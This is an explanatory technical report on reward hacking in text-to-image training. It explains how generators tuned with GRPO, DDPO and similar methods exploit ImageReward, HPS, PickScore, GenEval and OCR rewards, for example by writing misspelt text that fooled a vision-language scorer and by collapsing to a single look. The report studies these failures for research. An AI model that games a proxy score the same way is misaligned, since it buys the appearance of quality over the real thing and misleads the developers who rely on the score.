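# Reward hacking in text-to-image training: how ImageReward, HPS, PickScore, OCR accuracy and GenEval are gamed

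## How image generators are trained to raise automatic scores

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that produce a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers usually train them in two stages. First, the network learns from a huge set of captioned images, many of them from the web, until it can draw almost anything in roughly the mix of styles found in that set. Developers then tune this base model to produce the pictures people want, which match the prompt, show plausible bodies and look good. Nobody has a formula for these qualities, so the tuning raises a proxy reward, an automatic score that stands in for human judgement. Sometimes the score rises while the pictures get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

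### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise a little at a time. During training, the software mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where a larger $t$ means more noise, and the network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To make a new image, a program called the sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly uses the network to estimate the noise and removes part of it. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model used in much of the early work.

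Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the mixture lies on a straight line between the image $x_0$ and the noise $x_1$, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$. The network predicts the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which points from image to noise, and the sampler follows it backwards. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the flow-matching model that *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tunes, takes 40 steps by default. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the diffusion and flow-matching samplers, after some rescaling, to one rule: the next state is the current state plus the network's output times a step size. The standard flow-matching sampler is deterministic, so the starting noise, which the random seed sets, determines the picture. Diffusion samplers can also add a little fresh noise at every step, which matters for reinforcement learning.

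A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, which the network receives along with the noisy image at every step. Most systems then amplify the prompt's influence through classifier-free guidance. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler combines them as $w\,\epsilon(x_t, t, c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon(x_t, t)$, where $c$ is the prompt. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) uses $w = 5$, which gives five times the prompted prediction minus four times the unprompted one.

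### Why a score replaces people

Human judgement is too slow and expensive to use inside a training loop. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) call human evaluation the touchstone for generated images but note its labour costs and the difficulty of scaling it. Their annotators needed two months to produce valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, or about 137,000 pairs of images. A training run by Black and colleagues used 50,000 scored images in about four hours, more than three a second.

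This report follows five scores. Three are preference scores, which developers train on human choices between images:

- ImageReward learned from trained annotators' rankings of several images made for the same prompt.
- HPS, the Human Preference Score (versions 2 and 2.1 are the usual ones), learned from annotators' choices between images from a wide range of generators.
- PickScore learned from the choices of people who used a web app to generate pairs of images and rate them.

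The other two are rule-based rewards, computed by fixed rules from the output of another program:

- GenEval runs an object detector over the image and checks the objects, counts, colours and positions that the prompt named.
- OCR accuracy uses a text reader (OCR is optical character recognition) and counts how many character edits separate the text in the image from the text requested.

### What counts as reward hacking

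A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sets out the idea in symbols. Let $r^*(x, y)$ be how good output $y$ really is for prompt $x$, and $\tilde r(x, y)$ the proxy reward. The proxy gap is

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y).$$

Every proxy has such a gap somewhere, but hacking begins only when training systematically shifts the generator towards outputs with a high $\tilde r$ and a lower $r^*$. In a stricter definition, which the survey takes from Skalse and colleagues, optimising the proxy must lower the expected true reward. The mechanism is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher score usually does mean a better output. Strong optimisation then moves the model into regions that the scorer's training data barely covered, where superficial features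 can dominate the score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) argues that image generation is especially exposed to this because, unlike a mathematics problem, it rarely has a checkable right answer.

Ordinary training failure is easier to spot from the reward curve than reward hacking is. Liu and colleagues found that injecting too much noise during sampling ruined the images so thoroughly that the reward fell to zero and the run failed. A hacked run can have an excellent reward curve, and the damage shows only when somebody looks at the images or computes a held-out score, which is an automatic score not used in training.

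Training can also make a model's images too similar to each other. People who generate several images from one prompt generally want them to differ. When different seeds produce nearly the same image, the model has undergone diversity collapse, which Liu and colleagues count as reward hacking even if each image looks fine by itself.

### Four ways to raise a score

The simplest method is to generate several images, score them all and keep the best, without changing the generator. Xu and colleagues kept the best of 64 images, and Clark and colleagues used the best of 16 as a baseline. The unmodified base model still produces every image, which limits how much flaws in the scorer can distort the result. These versions require 16 or 64 generations for each image delivered, and Xu and colleagues gave that amount of computation as their reason for training the generator to produce preferred images.

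Another method is to search for better starting noise. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) keeps the generator's weights frozen, scores an image, calculates which small change to the initial noise would raise the score, makes that change and repeats the process up to 50 times. It uses one-step generators because gradients passed back through many denoising steps tend to explode or vanish. Each picture takes 20 to 50 seconds. Because the noise with the highest possible score might yield an image that exploits the scorer, *ReNO* stops early, adds a term that keeps the noise typical of random noise, and sums four scores (HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP, a measure of how well image and text match).

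A more drastic option is to change the generator's weights, using a method that depends on the score. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out that a human preference has no gradient, but a neural network trained to imitate it does. Developers can therefore trace the score back through the pixels into the generator and adjust each weight in the direction that raises it. ReFL, the method of Xu and colleagues, stops the denoising at a random late step, predicts the clean image from there, scores it and sends the gradient back through that one prediction. It stops late because ImageReward could reliably tell good generations from bad ones only after about 30 of the 40 steps. ReFL also keeps the original training loss to slow overfitting.

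DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, finishes the image before scoring it. In its basic form, it sends the gradient back through all 50 generation steps. The gradients grew so large that going back through fewer steps worked much better, and using only the last step made the most efficient use of computing time. DRaFT raised scores from a predictor of aesthetic ratings more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning method of Black and colleagues.

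Gradients are of little use when the reward is a count of detected objects or an edit distance, because such numbers jump instead of changing smoothly. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning needs only the final number. DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues, treats each denoising step as a decision. The sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the network's prediction, so the probability of every step is easy to compute. The update then makes the steps that led to high-scoring images more probable:

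$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $r(x_0, c)$ for the score of the finished image. The scorer can be a neural network, a detector or a file-size check.

DDPO relies on random steps, which a deterministic flow-matching sampler lacks. Liu and colleagues therefore added noise at each step, with a correction that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged at every noise level. Flow-GRPO combines this random sampler with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method first developed for language models. DanceGRPO, which appeared in the same month, applies GRPO to both diffusion and flow-matching models. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers on this approach since mid-2025.

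### One step of GRPO

Suppose the prompt asks for a photo of four giraffes and the reward is the counting part of GenEval. The current model first generates a group of images for this prompt (Liu and colleagues use 24). To save time, they run 10 denoising steps during training instead of 40. This makes the images blurrier, but the method only needs to compare them with each other.

The scorer then gives each image a reward. In a simplified group of four images, the detector might find four, three, three and two giraffes. Liu and colleagues' rule subtracts 0.25 from the reward for each missing giraffe, so the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5.

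Next comes the advantage of each image, its distance above or below the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The mean reward here is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18. The image with four giraffes gets an advantage of about +1.4, the one with two gets about −1.4, and the others get zero. Older methods such as PPO train a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves memory. Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but it also means that tiny differences in reward can produce advantages as large as those from big differences.

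The update comes last. For every denoising step of every image, the software computes the ratio $\rho_{t,i}$ between the probability of that step under the updated weights and its probability under the weights that generated the image. Training then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{t,i}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{t,i},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big].$$

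A positive advantage makes the steps behind an image more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to move far in a single update. All the steps of one image share the same advantage, whether they determined the layout or the texture of the fur. The cycle then repeats with new prompts and images from the updated model. Only the giraffe count enters the calculation, so if the images with correct counts also happen to have flatter lighting, the update makes flat lighting more likely too.

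The last term, $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the base model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Because each step is Gaussian, this divergence is the squared difference between the velocities that the two models predict, times a factor that depends on the noise level. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues used 0.04 for GenEval and OCR accuracy and 0.01 for PickScore.

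Researchers disagree about whether the penalty is worth having. Xue and colleagues leave it out by default because they saw minimal differences in performance without it. Liu and colleagues credit it with preventing reward hacking. The two findings may well be compatible, because Liu and colleagues reached 95% on GenEval both with and without the penalty, and their results differed only in image quality and preference scores, which were not part of the training reward.

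### Early sightings

Reward hacking has been reported since these methods were first used. Black and colleagues trained one model to make images that compress badly, using file size as the reward, and it ended up producing high-frequency noise with no recognisable content. In another experiment, the prompts asked for a given number of animals. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image, and the reward depended on how well the description matched the prompt. The image generator learned to raise its reward by adding written text. One image showed eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas", which was close enough to "six turtles" to mislead LLaVA. When they trained on ImageReward, the score from a separate aesthetic predictor began to fall within 25,000 scored images for one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park". They had no general remedy, and for the sample images in their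 paper they chose by hand the last saved version of each model before it deteriorated.

When Clark and colleagues trained a model on 45 animal names with the aesthetic predictor as the reward, the images improved at first, then lost diversity and converged on a single high-scoring look. A model trained on a mixture of scores sometimes drew elaborate images for prompts that asked for a simple drawing. Their method, DRaFT, raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score on the HPSv2 benchmark from 0.270 to 0.354, while the best ready-made generator in the same comparison, which included the newer SDXL, scored 0.279. But training on HPSv2 also made the pictures more colourful and less photorealistic, and Clark and colleagues describe unselected samples from an HPSv2-trained model as overfitted and less diverse.

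Clark and colleagues attributed such failures to deficient rewards, and thought faster optimisation would help by exposing the deficiencies sooner. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) rejects that diagnosis and offers a proof that collapse follows from the objective itself. Training maximises the average score, and the surest way to do that is to produce the top-scoring image every time, however good the scorer. Clark and colleagues had also tried dropout, randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic predictor's internal signals, but the images still collapsed. According to the proof's argument, this failed because dropout only replaces one reward to be maximised with another.

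The disagreement is partly about terminology, since the 2024 paper uses "reward hacking" to mean only the loss of diversity. Its argument does not explain the misspelt turtles, which came from an error in the scorer. But it implies that a more accurate scorer would not by itself restore variety, because a score that grades one image at a time does not measure variety across images.

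## How ImageReward, HPS and PickScore are built and where they disagree with people

ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 each start from an existing network trained on captioned images. Their developers collected human choices between images for the same prompt, then adjusted the network until it usually gave the preferred image a higher score. The scores therefore depend on the starting network, who made the choices, which images they saw and what instructions they were given.

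### The starting networks

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, has one encoder for text and one for images. Each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart, so the similarity of two vectors measures how well a picture fits a text. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, kept this design for PickScore:

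$$r(x, c) = T \; E_{\text{txt}}(c) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(x),$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x$ the image, $E_{\text{txt}}$ and $E_{\text{img}}$ the two encoders, and $T$ a scaling factor. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, also fine-tuned CLIP.

ImageReward is built on BLIP, another network for matching images and text. It combines text and image features through cross-attention, which relates individual words to parts of the picture, and a small network on top turns the result into one number. Xu and colleagues trained on the same data starting from BLIP and from CLIP, and reached 65.1% accuracy with BLIP and 63.0% with CLIP. The model overfitted quickly, so they froze 70% of its transformer layers.

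### Who chose, and what they were asked

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues drew on DiffusionDB, an open collection of real users' Stable Diffusion prompts and the resulting images. An algorithm selected 10,000 varied prompts with four to nine images each. A data annotation company helped recruit the judges, most of whom had at least a college-level education, and they trained on written guidelines. They rated each image for its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the set from best to worst. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back. This process produced about 137,000 pairs of compared images.

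Kirstain and colleagues collected PickScore's training data from unpaid users of a web app, which they publicised on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and this continued until the user changed the prompt. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of SDXL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The training set holds 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. These users knew what they wanted to see, while a hired annotator would have to guess it from the prompt. But the app asked only for a preference, so the data don't show whether someone chose an image for its accuracy or its lighting.

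The name HPS covers several models. The first was trained on about 25,000 choices users made between images. For HPS v2, Wu and colleagues collected 798,090 choices from 57 contractors. They took the prompts from DiffusionDB and from COCO Captions, a set of descriptions of everyday photographs, and cleaned them up with ChatGPT. Annotators were instructed to put aesthetics and fidelity before the match with the prompt, so an attractive picture could win even if it left out something in the prompt.

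HPS v2.1 followed in February 2024, and the official *HPS v2* repository describes it as trained on "higher quality datasets". The *HPS v2* package offers both versions and loads v2 by default, so "HPS" alone in a paper may refer to either version.

Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built *HPSv3* on Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, instead of CLIP. They collected 1.17 million comparisons in a dataset called HPDv3, which adds images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev, choices made by Midjourney users, and real photographs. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators were used for training.

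The photographs are included to show the model examples of the highest-quality images. Ma and colleagues chose them by scoring their collection with an automatic aesthetic predictor, an older proxy for human taste, and keeping the top tenth of each category. The new model's standard of excellence therefore depends partly on that predictor.

The older datasets are also less varied than their number of comparisons suggests. According to the supplement to *HPSv3*, the datasets behind ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 often have more than 100 images for the same prompt. Kirstain and colleagues partly compensated for this when training PickScore by giving less weight to examples with frequently repeated prompts.

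### From a choice to a score

A person who prefers one image to another supplies an order but no number. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the two. It gives every image a score and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference:

$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x_w$ is the winning image and $x_l$ the losing one. Xu and colleagues give an example with four pictures for the prompt "A painting of an ocean with clouds and birds", which score 0.6, 0.3, −1.4 and −2.0. The first leads the second by 0.3, and $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.57, so the model predicts that 57% of choices would favour the first. Its lead over the fourth is 2.6, which gives 93%. Adding ten points to all four scores would leave both predictions unchanged, so a score of 0.6 means nothing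 by itself. The two images in a training pair always share a prompt, so training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare.

Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c)\big).$$

The loss is only 0.07 if the judge preferred the first ocean picture to the fourth, but 2.67 if the judge preferred the fourth, in which case the update pushes the two scores strongly towards the opposite order. PickScore uses the same loss when the judge made a clear choice. For a tie, its target is 50% for each image, which moves the two scores closer together. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score instead of a single number. It averages the preference probability over both spreads, so a dubious label doesn't have to produce a confident ranking.

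The loss shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so it keeps rewarding wider gaps even after the order is right. When Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a reward of this kind to train their own scorer in *Think Before You Score*, the scores of preferred images kept climbing and those of rejected images kept falling, until they bunched at the two ends of the scale. A scorer can thus put two images in the right order even when the gap between their scores is a poor measure of how much better one of them is.

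### How often the scores agree with people

The standard test is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out image pairs in which the image people chose gets the higher score. The table shows this accuracy as a percentage on four test sets. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected the figures for the scores in *DiT-Reward*, and the rows for guessing and people come from the papers that introduced the test sets.

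| | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 56.8 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| CLIP, untuned | 60.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 61.6 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPS v2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| People | 68.0 | 65.3 | 78.1 and 85.0 | – |

ImageReward scores 61.1% on Pick-a-Pic, only about four points above the 56.8% expected from guessing. Guessing earns more than 50% because the test allows ties and gives half a point when either the user's choice or the score's prediction is a tie.

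ImageReward does about as well as one more annotator would, and clearly worse than a panel. Its 65.1% is close to the 65.3% of pairs on which two of Xu and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other. The annotators' majority verdict matched a researcher's choice 73.4% of the time, against 64.5% for ImageReward. The researchers agreed among themselves on 71.2% of pairs.

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it beat the 68.0% accuracy that people reached. Those people were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who had to guess what a stranger had preferred without knowing the stranger's purpose. Beating them is a real achievement, but a narrower one than "superhuman" suggests. On the HPDv2 test, HPS v2 scores between the two measures of human agreement that Wu and colleagues report, 78.1% and 85.0%.

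ImageReward beats PickScore by 3.5 points on the test set that came with ImageReward's training data, but trails by 9.4 points on Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's training data. Each model has learned the preferences of a particular group of people following particular instructions, along with whatever preferences the groups share.

Published accuracies also depend on who runs the test. Ma and colleagues reported 72.8% for HPSv3 on the Pick-a-Pic test, which would put it ahead of PickScore. Yang and colleagues ran the released HPSv3 model under PickScore's official protocol and got 65.1%, well behind PickScore. This difference of nearly eight points is larger than many of the gaps researchers cite as evidence that one model is better than another.

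On HPDv3, which contains images from newer generators, PickScore's accuracy drops from 79.8% to 65.6% and HPS v2's from 83.3% to 65.3%. Untuned CLIP does slightly worse than chance. Some of this probably reflects harder pairs, since HPSv3 also loses 8.5 points between the two sets. But new data alone would not have closed the gap, because when Ma and colleagues retrained CLIP under the same conditions as HPSv3, it reached only 63.5% on HPDv3. Qwen2-VL reached 66.3% with two billion parameters and 76.9% with seven billion. The new loss function contributed only 0.6 points of the 76.9%.

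HPSv3 trails other models in more recent tests. Bai and colleagues found that it scored 70.8% on GenAI-T2I and 60.2% on MMRB2-T2I, two benchmarks of judgements about generated images. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.1% and 74.4%. Bai and colleagues' own scorer, which writes a checklist for each prompt before grading the image, scored 71.2% and 67.9%. Liu, Huang and colleagues released a direct successor, HPSv3++, in 2026 and report that it beats HPSv3 by 9.8% on HPDv3.

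The scores match human judgment much better when ranking whole generators. Ma and colleagues compared each score's ranking with a human ranking and found correlations of 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPS v2, 0.81 for PickScore and 0.77 for ImageReward (1 would be a perfect match). Averaging over thousands of images cancels many individual mistakes. Averaging helps much less in GRPO, because each advantage comes from comparing a few images that one model made for one prompt.

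### Present objects, wrong places

Accuracy on preference pairs does not show what a score is based on. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing each image with one correct and one incorrect description and checking which description received the higher score. Because the image is the same both times, its beauty cannot decide the result.

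The older scores were good at detecting what is in a picture. When the wrong description added an object or attribute that was not there, ImageReward gave the correct one the higher score 96.1% of the time, HPS v2 91.9% and PickScore 81.6%. They did little or no better than guessing on WhatsUp, which tests where objects are. ImageReward scored 52.0%, PickScore 50.6% and HPS v2 50.0%, the same as guessing. On one of two counting tests they ranged from 52.8% to 56.2%. A score with these weaknesses does little to reward a generator for putting the cup to the left of the plate when the prompt asks for it.

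HPSv3 does far better on position, at 85.9%, but reaches only 62.7% on the same counting test. It scores 79.9% on detecting added objects, which is worse than all three older scores. Su and colleagues argue that training on preferences erodes abilities the underlying model already had. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model without such training, whether each image was a good picture of each description, and it scored 97.0% on WhatsUp and 98.3% on added objects. The comparison is imperfect, because they treat Qwen2.5-VL as HPSv3's starting point while Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL. But Su and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's data, and its visual understanding declined as well.

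They trace the problem to the form of the training pairs. A score can be split into two parts,

$$r(x, c) = r^{x}(x) + \tilde r(x, c),$$

where $r^{x}(x)$ is what the image would earn on average across all prompts, roughly its general attractiveness, and $\tilde r(x, c)$ is what it earns for fitting this particular prompt. The two images in an ordinary pair differ in both respects, and the loss sees only the total. If the more polished image usually wins, a network can lower its loss by grading polish and hardly checking the prompt.

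Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than untuned CLIP did, and that these images sometimes matched the prompt less well.

### When richer images score lower

The tuned scores also inherit a bias against elaborate pictures from CLIP and BLIP, so the more attractive image does not always score higher. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (ICCV 2025), Ba, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to expand simple prompts into detailed ones, then generated images from both. The images from the detailed prompts could score lower, which they call a scoring paradox.

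Moving from simple to refined prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo lowered the average CLIP score from 0.340 to 0.326 and BLIP's matching score from 0.831 to 0.757. ImageReward fell from 0.955 to 0.914, HPS v2 from 0.277 to 0.276 and PickScore from 22.034 to 22.012. The score from a predictor of aesthetic ratings, which does not use the prompt, rose from 6.555 to 6.780.

Their explanation starts from the information in an image, $I(v)$. One part, $I(v;t)$, is information that the image shares with the text. The rest, $I(v|t)$, is everything the text leaves out, such as texture, atmosphere and background. They approximate the CLIP score as

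$$\text{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t) + I(v|t)\big)}}.$$

Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information, in an example with invented numbers. A plain image shares 3 of them and contains 6 units of other detail, so its score is $3/\sqrt{4 \times 9} = 0.50$. A richer image shares 3.5 units but contains 12.5 units of other detail, so its score is $3.5/\sqrt{4 \times 16} \approx 0.44$. The richer image is more faithful to the prompt but scores lower, because detail the prompt doesn't mention appears only in the denominator. A similarity measure is highest when the image and text contain the same things, but no short prompt describes everything in a good picture.

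The formula also explains why the bias could go unnoticed for so long. While generators still got prompts wrong, improvements mostly added shared information, so the score rose with quality. The two conflict once a generator already depicts what the prompt says and improves only in other ways.

The average effect on the preference scores is small. Putting PickScore's drop of 0.022 into the Bradley–Terry formula as the gap between two images gives a predicted preference of 50.5% to 49.5%, and ImageReward's drop gives about 51% to 49%. Tuning on human choices seems to have removed most of the penalty found with untuned CLIP and BLIP, without producing a clear gain like the aesthetic predictor's.

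The bias looks even weaker in a second test by Ba and colleagues, but that test isolates the effect of the extra detail less well than the comparison within Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. They compared images from refined prompts with images that Pick-a-Pic users had preferred. PickScore ranked the refined image higher in 75% of pairs, HPS v2 in 72%, ImageReward in 58% and CLIP in 53%. The refined images came from newer generators, which probably helped them regardless of the prompt.

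Both tests also treat the richer image as the better one. That is often right, but someone who asks for a simple drawing does not want an intricate scene, and the generator that Clark and colleagues trained on a mixture of scores made this mistake. Ba and colleagues' replacement, the ICT score, stops rewarding similarity to the text above a threshold, and they train it to give every refined image full marks. It ranks the refined image first in 100% of their test pairs, but on pairs judged by Pick-a-Pic users it matches the users' choices only 65% of the time, ten percentage points less than PickScore. This gap suggests that the network has partly learned to recognise refined images as a type.

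### Images outside the annotated data

Held-out pairs usually come from the same generators and the same kind of judges as the training pairs, so a shortcut that works on one set works on the other. Suppose people prefer the glossier image in 80% of pairs. A score that measured only gloss would be 80% accurate, which is higher than PickScore's accuracy on the HPDv2 test. If a generator then learned to make every image glossy, gloss would no longer indicate quality, yet the score would continue to rise with it. The 80% figure would still be correct for the held-out pairs, but those pairs would no longer resemble the generator's images.

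The Bradley–Terry loss adds no protection, because it constrains the score only on images that people compared. Pick-a-Pic's users never saw images from a model trained for thousands of steps to maximise PickScore. The drop on HPDv3 shows how much accuracy can fall when the test images come from newer generators, even ones that nobody had tuned to exploit PickScore or HPS v2. An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show which images a score gets wrong. Researchers have found distorted objects that none of the scores they tested penalised, and scores that vary with the race and gender of the people shown.

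Reward models with similar accuracy can push a generator towards different flaws. Yang and colleagues built DiT-Reward from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and trained it on the same mixture of data as HPSv3. On the annotated pairs in HPDv3, DiT-Reward scores 77.6% and HPSv3 scores 76.9%. When they tuned the same generator on each score, tuning on HPSv3 tended to exaggerate saturation and contrast, while tuning on DiT-Reward was more likely to leave colours muted and add faces that did not belong.

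HPSv3++ adds training images from generators at different stages of reinforcement learning to help fill this gap. These added images have no human labels, so they expose the scorer to the output of tuned generators without indicating which images people would choose.

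## How GenEval and OCR accuracy are computed and what they ignore

Unlike the preference scores, GenEval and OCR accuracy don't measure how attractive an image is. Their rules are simple and public, but they are applied to the output of neural networks (an object detector, CLIP, a text reader) that make mistakes.

### How GenEval checks an image

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) is a benchmark designed to compare finished image generators. A script produced its 553 prompts by filling six templates with random words. The objects come from the 80 categories of COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. The script also draws from ten colours, the numbers two to four, and the positions above, below, left of and right of.

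GenEval uses Mask2Former, an object detector trained on COCO. The detector outlines and names each object it recognises and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. For most prompts, GenEval accepts any object scoring above 0.3. At that threshold, the detector reported too many objects when several of one kind appeared together, so counting prompts require 0.9.

Only counting prompts limit the number of objects. An image for "a photo of a book and a laptop" passes even if it contains three books and two laptops. Counting prompts can also be misjudged, because an object is counted only if the detector's confidence reaches the high threshold of 0.9. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, a half-formed fifth one with a confidence of 0.8 isn't counted, but a well-formed fourth giraffe standing partly behind another may not be counted either.

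Position depends on the boxes that the detector draws around the two objects. Object B counts as being to the right of object A if

$$x_B > x_A + 0.1\,(w_A + w_B),$$

where $x$ is the horizontal centre of a box and $w$ its width. The other directions have matching rules. The margin keeps the program from finding a direction between two objects that nearly coincide, but it can also fail a correct picture. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, give the example of a suitcase under a table. Suppose the table's box is 400 pixels tall, the suitcase's is 300, and both stand on the same floor. The suitcase's centre is then 50 pixels lower than the table's. The rule asks for 70, so the image fails.

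To check colour, the program crops the image to the object's box and paints everything outside the object's outline grey. CLIP then picks the best match among the ten colours, which exclude grey because grey objects are easily confused with black or white ones. Cropping and greying matter most for prompts with two coloured objects. With the whole image as input, CLIP's answers agreed with people's barely more than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Cropping and greying raised this to 0.49, compared with 0.65 between human annotators.

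An image passes only if it meets every requirement that GenEval checks. The overall score is the average of the pass rates for the six kinds of prompt.

### Agreement with people in 2023

Ghosh and colleagues collected five crowdworker annotations for each of 1,200 images. The images came in equal parts from Stable Diffusion 2.1, another generator called IF-XL, and a web collection that they searched with CLIP. GenEval's verdicts matched the annotators' 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 images where all five annotators agreed, GenEval matched them in 91% of cases. A plain CLIP similarity score, with a pass mark tuned separately for each kind of prompt, matched the annotators 80% of the time overall and 87% of the time on the unanimous cases.

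| Kind of prompt | Example: "a photo of ..." | GenEval and people agree (%) | People agree with each other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | a backpack | 95 | 99 |
| Two objects | a baseball bat and a fork | 80 | 87 |
| Counting | three apples | 82 | 90 |
| Colour | a black teddy bear | 81 | 85 |
| Position | a cake below a baseball bat | 82 | 80 |
| Two coloured objects | a white toilet and a red apple | 80 | 85 |

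The 95% for single objects is about what a program would have scored by passing every image, because almost all of those images were correct.

Ghosh and colleagues also described where GenEval goes wrong. The detector's outline of an object sometimes includes its holes, and whatever shows through them can cause errors in the colour check. The detector may also put overlapping objects of the same kind in one box. It is less reliable on clip art and other simple drawings, which differ from the photographs in COCO. GenEval is limited to COCO's categories, so it can count people but not their fingers. It also doesn't check how realistic each object looks, which the crowdworkers rated on a scale from 1 to 3.

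### From benchmark to reward

Pass or fail is an awkward reward for GRPO. If all 24 images in a group fail, they all score zero and the method has nothing to compare. Liu and colleagues kept GenEval's official detection pipeline but gave partial credit. For counting, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects detected and $N_{\text{ref}}$ the number requested. This is why three giraffes out of four earned 0.75 in the earlier example, where the benchmark would give zero. Five giraffes would earn 0.75 too. For position and colour prompts, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the position or colour is right as well.

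The training prompts came from GenEval's own scripts, and any that matched a test prompt were removed, even if the two objects came in the opposite order. The mix focused on the base model's weaknesses, with seven position prompts for every five counting prompts and no single-object prompts. The test prompts are new combinations of words, but the templates, object names and detector are the same in training and testing. If the generator learns to exploit a mistake in the detector, its test score also goes up.

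### How OCR accuracy marks a sign

In the text task of Liu and colleagues, every prompt asks for a sign that says something, with the exact words in quotation marks. GPT-4o wrote 20,000 such prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. A text reader transcribes the image, and the reward is

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\ 0\right).$$

$N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the transcribed text into the target. $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters in the target. For example, the target "OPEN DAILY" has ten characters, including the space. If the sign reads "OPEN DALY", the edit distance is 1 and the image scores 0.9.

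Liu and colleagues report the average of this reward as their text accuracy. A model that got one letter wrong on every ten-letter sign would therefore score 90%, even though none of those signs would be right.

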